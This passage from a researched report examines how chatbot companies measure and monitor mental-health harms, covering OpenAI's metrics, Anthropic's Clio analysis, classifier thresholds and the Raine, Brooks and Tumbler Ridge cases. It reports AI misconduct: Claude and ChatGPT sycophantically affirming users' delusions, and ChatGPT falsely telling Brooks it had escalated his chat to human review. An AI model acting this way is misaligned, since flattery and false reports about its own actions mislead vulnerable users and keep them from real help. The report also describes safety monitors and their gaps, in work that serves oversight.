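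OpenAI could narrow the range by counting how many different accounts it marks over a year, but false marks would build up because random mistakes affect new people each time, while real symptoms tend to recur in the same person. If a classifier wrongly marked a random 0.05% of unaffected users every week, about 2.6% of unaffected users would have at least one false mark within a year.

### Counting harmful replies

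In October 2025 OpenAI also published three sets of numbers about the quality of ChatGPT's replies.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies on hard test conversations, before and after the update | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

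The first row comes closest to what outsiders want to know, but it gives only relative changes. A 65% fall could mean that non-compliant replies went from 10% of the relevant conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Applied to the 1.8 million weekly messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, a rate of 3.5% would leave 63,000 non-compliant replies a week, and a rate of 0.35% would leave 6,300. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so nobody outside the company could calculate the actual number. "Non-compliant" is also broader than "harmful", because it covers any reply that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's guidelines.

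The last row is easy to misread as a failure rate for average use. OpenAI built its suicide and self-harm tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it states in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the error rates don't represent average use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported OpenAI as admitting that, 9% of the time, ChatGPT doesn't direct people to resources such as crisis helplines. That figure appears to come from the 91% score on these tests. The real failure rate could be much lower, but we can't tell from the test score how much lower.

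Results from hard tests and real use can disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% on the mental health test, down from 94% for the model it replaced. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one. These suggested a slight improvement in mental health replies, but with low statistical confidence, because bad replies were so rare and the tests so small that the margins of error were wide.

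In 2026 OpenAI began publishing absolute rates, using a method it describes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company takes past conversations, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and grades that replacement automatically. Because the conversations come from real use, the share of bad replacements is a forecast of the rate after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time for categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

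OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) predicts that disallowed replies in the mental health category would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. OpenAI considers the fall statistically significant, but at its threshold about one in 10 categories with no real change would appear to have changed by chance, and OpenAI did not adjust for testing many categories at once.

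The 0.02% rate can't be applied to all 18 billion weekly replies to conclude that 3.6 million a week are bad replies about mental health. OpenAI sampled only users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and people who fear surveillance may be more likely to opt out. It excluded conversations with images or audio. It tested only one final reply per conversation, so a delusional exchange of 300 messages was no more likely to be selected than a single question about cooking. The rate also doesn't account for ChatGPT's safeguards outside the model, and OpenAI warns that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

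The new rate can't be combined with the October 2025 figures either, because the two probably use different definitions, samples and graders. Combining them would imply that ChatGPT gives more disallowed mental health replies than it receives messages showing signs of psychosis or mania, which were 0.01% of all messages.

OpenAI's harassment forecasts show how much an estimate can depend on the method. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would break the company's harassment policy, and warned that the experimental method sometimes produced significant bias. In July, OpenAI forecast a rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it compared them using the July method. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement therefore probably came from changes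 in OpenAI's method.

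## Usage analytics that keep individual chats unread

OpenAI's forecasts grade one reply at a time. To learn what happens over whole conversations, a company needs someone or something to read them from start to finish, and few users would want an employee to do it. In December 2024, Anthropic published a method called *Clio*, short for "Claude insights and observations", in which Claude reads the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

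### From single chats to groups

Clio starts with a random sample of chats and processes them in five steps.

1. A small, cheap model reads each chat and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into clusters, often thousands of them.
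3. Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A stronger model reads 50 descriptions from inside each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a title and a short summary that fit the first set but not the second, again without personal details.
5. Another model rates each summary from 1 to 5 for how easily it could identify someone, and Clio deletes the ones that contain private information.

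Analysts can then browse the surviving clusters on a map or as a tree that runs from broad subjects to narrow ones. For the day Nora typed in number plates, the description might be "The user asked for help recording vehicles parked near their home," which is accurate but leaves out everything that would worry her sister.

The audit in the last step checks whether a summary could identify someone, regardless of how sensitive its subject is. Its instructions include an example summary about severe suicidal thoughts, which gets the best privacy score because it could describe a great many people. So Clio can report on mental health crises as long as enough users have similar ones.

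### Checks on the method

Staff compared 200 chats with Clio's descriptions of them and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most of the errors came from long chats about several subjects, where the description left out some of the user's requests. This is a concern because delusional conversations tend to be long. When a long chat included something harmful, the description usually mentioned it, but this depended on the model detecting the harm.

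Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole process on about 19,500 invented chats in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second invented set, covering 18 worrying topics, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because Claude tended to avoid writing or discussing such material and partly because some topics overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Each topic made up about a twentieth of the data on average, so the test was much easier than finding a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000.

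An automated privacy auditor found identifying information in about 10% of 5,000 raw chats, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries. The auditor is a prompted model that was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, which is good evidence but not a mathematical guarantee.

### Mistakes in existing classifiers

Anthropic used Clio to check its existing classifiers, which flag conversations for breaking its rules. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each of 500,000 chats was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its chats that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

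The clusters where they disagreed pointed to mistakes. The classifiers often flagged harmless chats about CVs and job applications, possibly because those contain many personal details. They also flagged programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the chats in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

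The ratings can also be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated them as correct because they correlated fairly well (0.84) with staff ratings of 200 chats. The comparison also detects only mistakes that affect a large part of a cluster. If the classifiers missed one suicidal student among 2,000 chats about exam stress, the cluster's averages would barely change. None of the published examples involves delusions or suicide.

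### 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for harm directly. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Claude Haiku 4.5, a light model, first removed chats that were very unlikely to involve the kinds of harm under study, such as coding help, and chats in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.

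A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these on the three harm scales and on four scales for the user's state: vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. If a harm rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of the study.

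| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 | Not measured |

The percentages correspond to about 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion and about 720 in which the user visibly adopted a false belief. Many of the 720 may have been rated only moderate. About 7,200 conversations were rated moderate or severe for reality distortion, so the user visibly adopted a false belief in roughly one in 10 of them. For actions, the share was about one in 50, probably in part because an action counts only if the user disowns it in the same chat.

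Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have severe reality distortion in 76,000 of them. They apply Claude's rate to other chatbots, although they expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

Harm rates depend on what people talk about. In relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of conversations had at least one moderate or severe harm rating, according to the paper, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. Society and culture had the next highest rate, followed closely by healthcare and wellness, both at 5 to 6%. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations and had a rate close to zero. If almost no severe reality distortion occurred in the software conversations, leaving them out would raise its overall rate from 0.076% to about 0.13%. A service whose users do less programming could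 therefore have a much higher rate than Claude even if it handled every personal conversation equally well.

For conversations rated moderate or severe, Opus described what the chatbot and the user did, and Clio clustered the descriptions. In one cluster of severe cases, Claude agreed over 30 to 50 or more exchanges that the user was a target of surveillance or persecution. It treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof, using phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked "am I crazy?" and brought more people into the supposed plot. In another cluster, Claude affirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets, chosen ones or God, and did not recommend professional help. If Nora had kept all three weeks in one chat with Claude and received the same replies, her chat would probably have been placed in the first cluster instead of with those of people worried about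 burglars.

Across the 132 clusters of moderate and severe reality distortion, flattering agreement was the most common mechanism, and outright invention was rare. In most clusters the problem worsened as the conversation went on, which fits the amplification spiral that Augustin and colleagues describe. The phrases in capitals need some caution because Clio's summaries contain illustrative quotations, not users' or Claude's exact words. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries didn't always match the transcripts perfectly.

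The researchers also looked for a trend over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe harm ratings rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, and the mix of people who send ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users send ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated chats.

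### Testing the severe count

Sampling error is small: with about 1,140 severe cases, it would put the rate somewhere between 0.072% and 0.081%. Possible errors in the labels add much more uncertainty.

The light model used for screening misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 user-rated conversations, it discarded 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it also discarded 12% of the severe cases in the main sample, correcting for this would raise their rate modestly, to about 0.086%. However, the test treated Opus's ratings as correct, so it would miss any harmful chat that both models misjudged. The two samples also differed, since the light model removed 78% of the user-rated conversations but 93% of the main sample.

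The ratings are less well supported. Opus came within one level of the human's rating over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass whenever the right answer was none, mild or moderate. On ordinary traffic, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time for reality distortion without finding any severe cases.

Even if every rating is within one level of the right answer, the severe count can be far off, because moderate cases of reality distortion outnumber severe ones by about five to one. Suppose Opus's only mistake is to rate one in 10 truly moderate conversations as severe. Then only about 460 of the 1,140 conversations rated severe really are, and the true rate is 0.031%. Suppose instead that its only mistake is to rate a third of truly severe conversations as moderate. Then the true rate is 0.114%.

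If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for nearly all the severe ratings. The human check of 50 conversations, which deliberately included extra severe ones, can't rule this out. By the rule of three, even no errors in 50 harmless conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

The clusters are some evidence that most of the severe ratings weren't random mistakes, because the descriptions of randomly misrated conversations would be unlikely to form coherent groups about surveillance and divine missions. But clustering also revealed systematic mistakes, as it had with Anthropic's older classifiers. The scale for treating the chatbot as an authority flagged many users who instead made Claude call them "Master". One group of users rated moderately vulnerable was writing long role-plays about fictional characters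 in crisis.

The figures for actual harm are the least well validated. Sharma and colleagues adjusted those classifiers until they gave sensible answers on a handful of known cases. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious errors while they searched for those cases. Yet if the classifier wrongly flagged only 5% of the 7,200 moderate and severe conversations, those errors would make up about half of the 720 cases in which it found that a user had adopted a false belief. The classifiers also miss harm that users never mention in the chat, so the figures could be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating any of their rates as precise.

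### Emotional use of ChatGPT and Claude

Two studies from 2025 examined the broader question of how often people turn to chatbots for emotional reasons. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than three million conversations, without anyone reading the conversations. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

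"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" used 25 classifiers. Five broad ones checked conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The other 20 checked for narrower cues, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name, and ran only if a related broad classifier had flagged the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, but the narrow classifiers never examine a conversation that the broad ones miss.

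The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the researchers added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users" and kept following them. They tracked about 6,000 heavy users over three months and compared power users with randomly chosen voice users. The system attached each label to an internal user identifier but did not store the text for the study.

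Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. A platform-wide average would hide that group. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers detected their cues three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users and ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people, because usage data alone can't show what effect the chatbot had.

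Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations. For the platform data, the classifiers worked from transcripts, which omit vocal cues such as a shaking voice. The team tested each classifier on only a small set of examples. One version of the system checked messages individually and flagged the whole conversation if any message triggered it. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, a harmless chat of 100 messages would have a 63% chance of being flagged. For the platform data, the team avoided this problem by having the model judge each conversation as a whole.

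None of the five broad classifiers asked about delusions. Nora wouldn't have been in the main analysis anyway, because she typed.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio to analyse about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. The researchers first removed chats for creating content, such as stories and blog posts, then kept those in which people sought personal advice, coaching, counselling, company, or romantic or sexual role-play. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

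Such shares depend heavily on the definition. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations, in which about 6% of chats sought personal advice. Career questions made up 26% of those advice chats and personal finance another 11%, so emotional use had not necessarily doubled.

In the 2025 study, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. The researchers also compared the tone of each user's first three messages with that of the last three, which were slightly more positive on average. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring.

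Change in a user's tone over a chat is a poor measure for detecting delusions and suicide risk. A man who is told that he has overturned modern physics will probably sound happier by the end of the chat. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) includes the instructions for rating tone, which tell the model to ignore the subject matter completely and give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. The measure would therefore record an improvement if a suicidal person became calm after deciding to end their life.

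Anthropic stated that the study did not examine delusion reinforcement or extreme use, so its result isn't evidence that these were absent. Removing creative writing may also have removed some relevant chats, since some delusional conversations appear to begin as fiction. Three human raters labelled 100 conversations to check the automated labels. Agreement ranged from 84% for the type of conversation to 94% for whether it was content creation.

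### When the cluster is too small

Clio's minimum cluster size protects people with unusual problems from being identified, but it can also hide those problems from analysts. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million will contain about 10 cases. If Clio groups chats by topic, those cases will probably be scattered, with one among questions about neighbours and another among chats about physics. Even if all 10 formed a single cluster, a minimum of 50 accounts would remove it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

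The usual remedy is to have a classifier gather suspicious conversations before Clio groups them. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion were only about 0.5% of the sample. Once the classifier had separated them, they formed clusters averaging about 55 conversations, large enough to describe without exposing anybody. Anthropic had similarly used Claude before the 2024 US elections to pick out political conversations for Clio to group.

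Processing more chats would also help, and the cost is manageable. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, processing 50 million conversations would cost about $24,000, and they would contain about 50 cases of a one-in-a-million harm. The classifier would still have to find those cases without producing so many false positives that the real ones are missed.

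A classifier can gather only the kinds of conversation somebody has defined, so using one gives up part of Clio's original purpose of finding problems nobody had thought to look for. A broad definition keeps some of that ability. Sharma and colleagues looked for severe attachment to the chatbot in general, and clustering revealed a specific group of users who believed they were awakening a conscious AI.

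When Anthropic investigates safety problems, it can also turn off the size limit so that Clio keeps small clusters, and skip the privacy audit. A few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. These changes make small groups visible by removing some of the protection that ordinary Clio results give users.

### When the harm builds over many chats

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single transcripts. If a user like Nora opened a new chat every morning, the researchers could not have compared her first week with her third, even with a bigger sample or a better classifier.

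Random sampling makes it even harder to see change. If Nora had 20 short chats and an analyst sampled one chat in every 100, the sample would have less than a 2% chance of including at least two of hers. In Anthropic's study of emotional use, users averaged no more than 1.15 conversations each in any category, so a few heavy users didn't dominate the results, but most people appeared only once.

Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and that studying each user's chats together could help it recognise patterns that develop over time. The ChatGPT study shows that this is technically possible. A company could run a classifier on all of a person's chats and keep only each chat's date and rating. Nora's record might show "none" for most of the first week, "mild" on several days in the second and "moderate" on day 19, and the company could see the change without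 anyone reading her messages. But it would hold an ongoing record of her mental state, linked to her account.

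## Automated flags on live conversations

A company that holds such a record can use it to intervene as well as to count cases, and mistakes matter far more when it intervenes. The classifier that finds 90 of the 100 real cases in a million conversations also wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones. An analyst can correct a total for those errors, but a later correction doesn't help the families affected if every flag sends a text to the user's parents. In that case, 9,999 families get a frightening false alarm, and the families of the 10 missed users get no warning.

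### From a score to a response

A live monitoring system scores each message, combines the scores over a conversation or account, compares the result with a threshold, and then responds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of these steps, mainly for threats of violence.

OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer), blocklists, and hash-matching for scoring. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprints of files with those of known harmful files. Blocklists and hash-matching find only what somebody has already listed, so they are little use for detecting delusions, which differ between users.

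Other companies have announced narrower systems. In December 2025 Anthropic described a small classifier on Claude.ai that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction, and shows a banner with links to helplines. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced a cruder system in 2024, in which certain phrases about suicide triggered a pop-up with a helpline. A list of phrases might wrongly flag jokes, such as the one about the jammed printer.

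Single messages are often ambiguous, so combining them helps. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones, but its description doesn't explain how it adds them up. One simple method is a running total that fades. Each day the system keeps 90% of yesterday's total and adds the new score:

total today = 0.9 × total yesterday + score today

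Suppose a classifier gives Nora's chats 0.02 a day in the first week, 0.2 a day in the second, 0.3 a day from day 15, and 0.6 on day 19, when she asks about microphones. A system that judges each day separately and flags scores above 0.5 reacts on day 19. A running total that discounts older scores passes 1 on day 14, five days earlier. The total for a mildly anxious user who scores 0.05 every day levels off at 0.5. But the total for a novelist who scores 0.2 every day while writing a paranoid narrator passes 1 in a week.

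The right threshold depends on the response that follows. Let s be the chance that a flagged user is a real case, B the good that the response does for a real case, and C the harm it does to someone flagged by mistake. Responding does more good than harm when sB is greater than (1 − s)C, which is the same as

s > C / (B + C)

If one well-timed crisis message does as much good as 199 needless ones do harm, the system should send it whenever s is above 0.5%. If a mistaken police visit does as much harm as a justified one prevents, s has to be above 50% before police are sent. The formula works only if s is a real probability, and a classifier's "90% confidence" may not be one. When cases are rare, far fewer than 90% of the messages with that score may be real cases.

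OpenAI has several responses available, and a false alarm costs more with some than with others.

| Response | Who or what decides | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources in the reply | The model | A moment's annoyance |
| Switch to a safer model | Software | A change of tone that the user may find puzzling |
| Notice to a parent | Software and trained reviewers | A frightened family and a teenager who feels betrayed |
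| Suspension of the account | Trained reviewers | Lost access until an appeal succeeds |
| Report to police | Reviewers, after a deeper investigation | A police visit, with some risk of injury |

Parents can get a notice only if they have linked their account to their teenager's. The notice gives them the information they need to keep the teenager safe, but they can't read the chat. In April 2026 OpenAI was planning similar notices for adults, who would choose a trusted contact in advance. Police reports are for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, so they would not normally cover someone who is a danger only to themselves.

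The number of available reviewers limits how many automated flags can get human review, so the threshold for review is partly a staffing decision. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff, not counting time spent on false alarms.

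### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and the following counts are allegations by their lawyers, Edelson PC, in the *First Amended Complaint*.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and uploaded image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By then the user was exchanging over 300 messages a day with ChatGPT, so about 1% of them were flagged.

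The weekly count is stronger evidence than most of the individual scores. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, a healthy user who sent 2,100 messages a week would get about two false flags a week, and random errors would almost never produce 20.

The complaint also cites OpenAI documentation that lists the software's accuracy on self-harm content as up to 99.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure for content this rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.95% of messages.

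The software allegedly missed the most urgent item, Adam's last photograph, which showed a noose. According to the complaint, its self-harm score was 0%. Months of earlier messages made the photograph's meaning plain, and ChatGPT's replies, as quoted in the complaint, responded to that meaning. An image classifier given only the image has none of this context.

The complaint presents the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation software as a public tool that anyone can run on saved messages. OpenAI's internal logs would show which scores the company had while Adam was alive.

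OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

Both sides' figures can be true. If they are, the software often detected the danger, and 23 messages would have crossed even a 90% threshold. The system failed in its response, because ChatGPT repeatedly gave only the mildest one. OpenAI introduced its notices to parents that autumn, after Adam's death.

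The family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The complaint argues that OpenAI could easily have done this, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted books. Morrin and colleagues' comparison with a psychotherapist who walks out is a reason not to end the conversation without offering further help. Dr Whiteside, a clinician interviewed by Psychiatric Times (2025), suggests that the chatbot first judge how urgent the danger is and, in an acute crisis, offer to connect the user with a crisis line and help them through the next ten minutes. The two proposals are compatible if the chatbot stops discussing methods but stays with the user until a person answers.

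### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, had a three-week conversation of more than a million words with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript and analyzed it with classifiers that OpenAI had built and published as part of its research with MIT.

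Adler applied automated flags to a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five percentage points, so the true rates were likely high.

How well the classifiers would work as an alarm depends on how often they flag ordinary conversations, which these rates don't show. If they also found unwavering agreement in 60% of replies about spreadsheets, they would flag an enormous number of harmless chats. OpenAI could check by running the classifiers on a random sample of its users' conversations.

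One practical advantage of the classifiers is that they score the chatbot's replies instead of the user's state of mind. A flag on Nora's messages suggests that she may be ill, while a flag on ChatGPT's replies means only that it has been agreeing with someone for a very long time. OpenAI can respond to the second kind by switching models or suggesting a fresh chat, and nobody has to contact Nora's sister, so a false alarm does little harm.

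It isn't clear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live chats at the time, and Futurism notes that the company had not said it was. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports Adler's view that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". On either account, OpenAI had the means of detection but did not connect it to a response, so the choice of threshold was not a factor.

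Once Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT made matters worse by falsely telling him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the chat had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT had no ability to do this, but the messages were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained one. A user who believes such a message has less reason to contact the company or look for help elsewhere.

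### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented decision about a flag concerns violence towards other people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account without telling the police. Canadian police allege that about eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

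Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation of the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to police. They closed the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referral at the time.

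Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, adds that the chats described gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police.

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for recognising banned users who return had not detected her.

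Detection caught the first account but missed the second. The threshold for police referral was too high by OpenAI's later standard. Some months before the letter, the company loosened its referral criteria so that a user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today. The letter mentions no search through accounts banned under the old criteria, which might have brought this one up again before the attack.

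The ban was also a weak response. It stopped OpenAI from monitoring one account without ending the user's access to ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether the police could have prevented an attack that was still eight months away.

This case alone can't show where the threshold should be. That also depends on how many users wrote similar things and never hurt anybody, a number the letter doesn't include. If there were 5,000 of them, a rule that caught this account would also have sent police to those 5,000.

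Evidence about the case is still emerging. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting the British Columbia privacy commissioner's demand for documents. In December a US judge ordered the release of the chats with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Days later, McQue's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reported on new court filings that quote the chats and allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings. If the chats on the first account contain a specific plan, OpenAI's reviewers misjudged the account even by the old threshold.

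### The case for wider monitoring

The argument for monitoring more chats and acting on more flags depends on four claims: that people in danger tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, that software can identify those people, that responding to flags does more good than harm, and that people will keep confiding once they know about the monitoring.

The Raine case supports the claim about confiding. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if Raine's parents had not searched his devices after his death. But Morrin and colleagues warn that some of the patients at highest risk say very little. Automated flags cannot detect a danger that the user never mentions, whatever the threshold.

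Whether software can pick out affected users well enough depends on the number of false alarms. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a system that wrongly flags one unaffected user in 1,000 each week will flag about 1.2 million people by mistake. Having people review the flags helps a great deal, but if reviewers reject 95% of the false alarms, 60,000 people a week still get a response they didn't need. Most of them won't be bothered by a helpline number, but sending police to all of them would mean more than three million needless visits a year.

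Even a correct flag can lead to harm if the response to it is wrong. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder who had come to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT at first seemed to encourage him, then urged him to seek help. The same day, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

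Those officers were not responding to a flag from OpenAI. An automatic report would have sent them to the same man, though it could also have warned them of what he intended. A crisis team or a trusted contact would often be safer than the police, but by March Nora might believe that a contact she had chosen in January was part of the plot.

There is also little evidence on whether the milder responses work. The improvements OpenAI published in October 2025 are in how well ChatGPT's replies follow its guidelines or satisfy clinicians. They don't show whether people who received a crisis message were safer a month later. OpenAI could learn more by randomly varying the wording or timing of the message and asking users who agree to take part how they are doing afterwards.

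The hardest effect to measure is users no longer disclosing serious problems to the chatbot. A teenager who learns that a chat can lead to a message to his parents may stop mentioning suicide, or move to a service with no monitoring. He then produces no flags, so the company's figures improve. He has lost something useful if the chatbot had been steering him towards a helpline, but he may be better off if it had been deepening his despair.

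Supporters of monitoring can point to therapists, who may break confidentiality when a life is in danger and whose patients still confide in them. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist usually knows the patient and explains the limits of confidentiality at the start, while a chatbot user may never have read the company's policy.

These objections are much weaker when the response stays inside the chat. Stanford HAI describes research on delusional spirals by Jared Moore, who points out that chatbots tend to prolong conversations and have no way to "tap the brakes" or route an unstable person towards help. A company could, for example, switch the conversation to a more cautious model or suggest a break without reporting anybody. Wider monitoring is easier to justify for these responses than for police reports, which need much stronger evidence about the individual.

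Developers cannot monitor conversations with a model that runs on the user's own computer. Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer never receives the messages, so it cannot score them, and it has no account to suspend. A company that hosts the same model as an online service can monitor its customers' chats, but someone who runs it at home can leave out any classifier that came with it. The developer can train the model to respond safely before release, but other people can later retrain it to behave differently.

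## Reports and transcripts from users and families

When automated monitoring misses a harmful chat, or nobody is monitoring, the harm becomes known only if someone reports it. Users and their relatives know things that a company's servers never record, such as a lost job or a hospital stay. But reporting is voluntary, and many of the people worst affected don't want to do it.

### Thumbs up for a delusion

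The easiest way to report a bad reply is to press the thumbs-down button. Sharma and colleagues checked how well these ratings reveal harm, using the same set of about 500,000 rated Claude conversations they had examined for a trend over time. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, both overall and in every subject area they checked.

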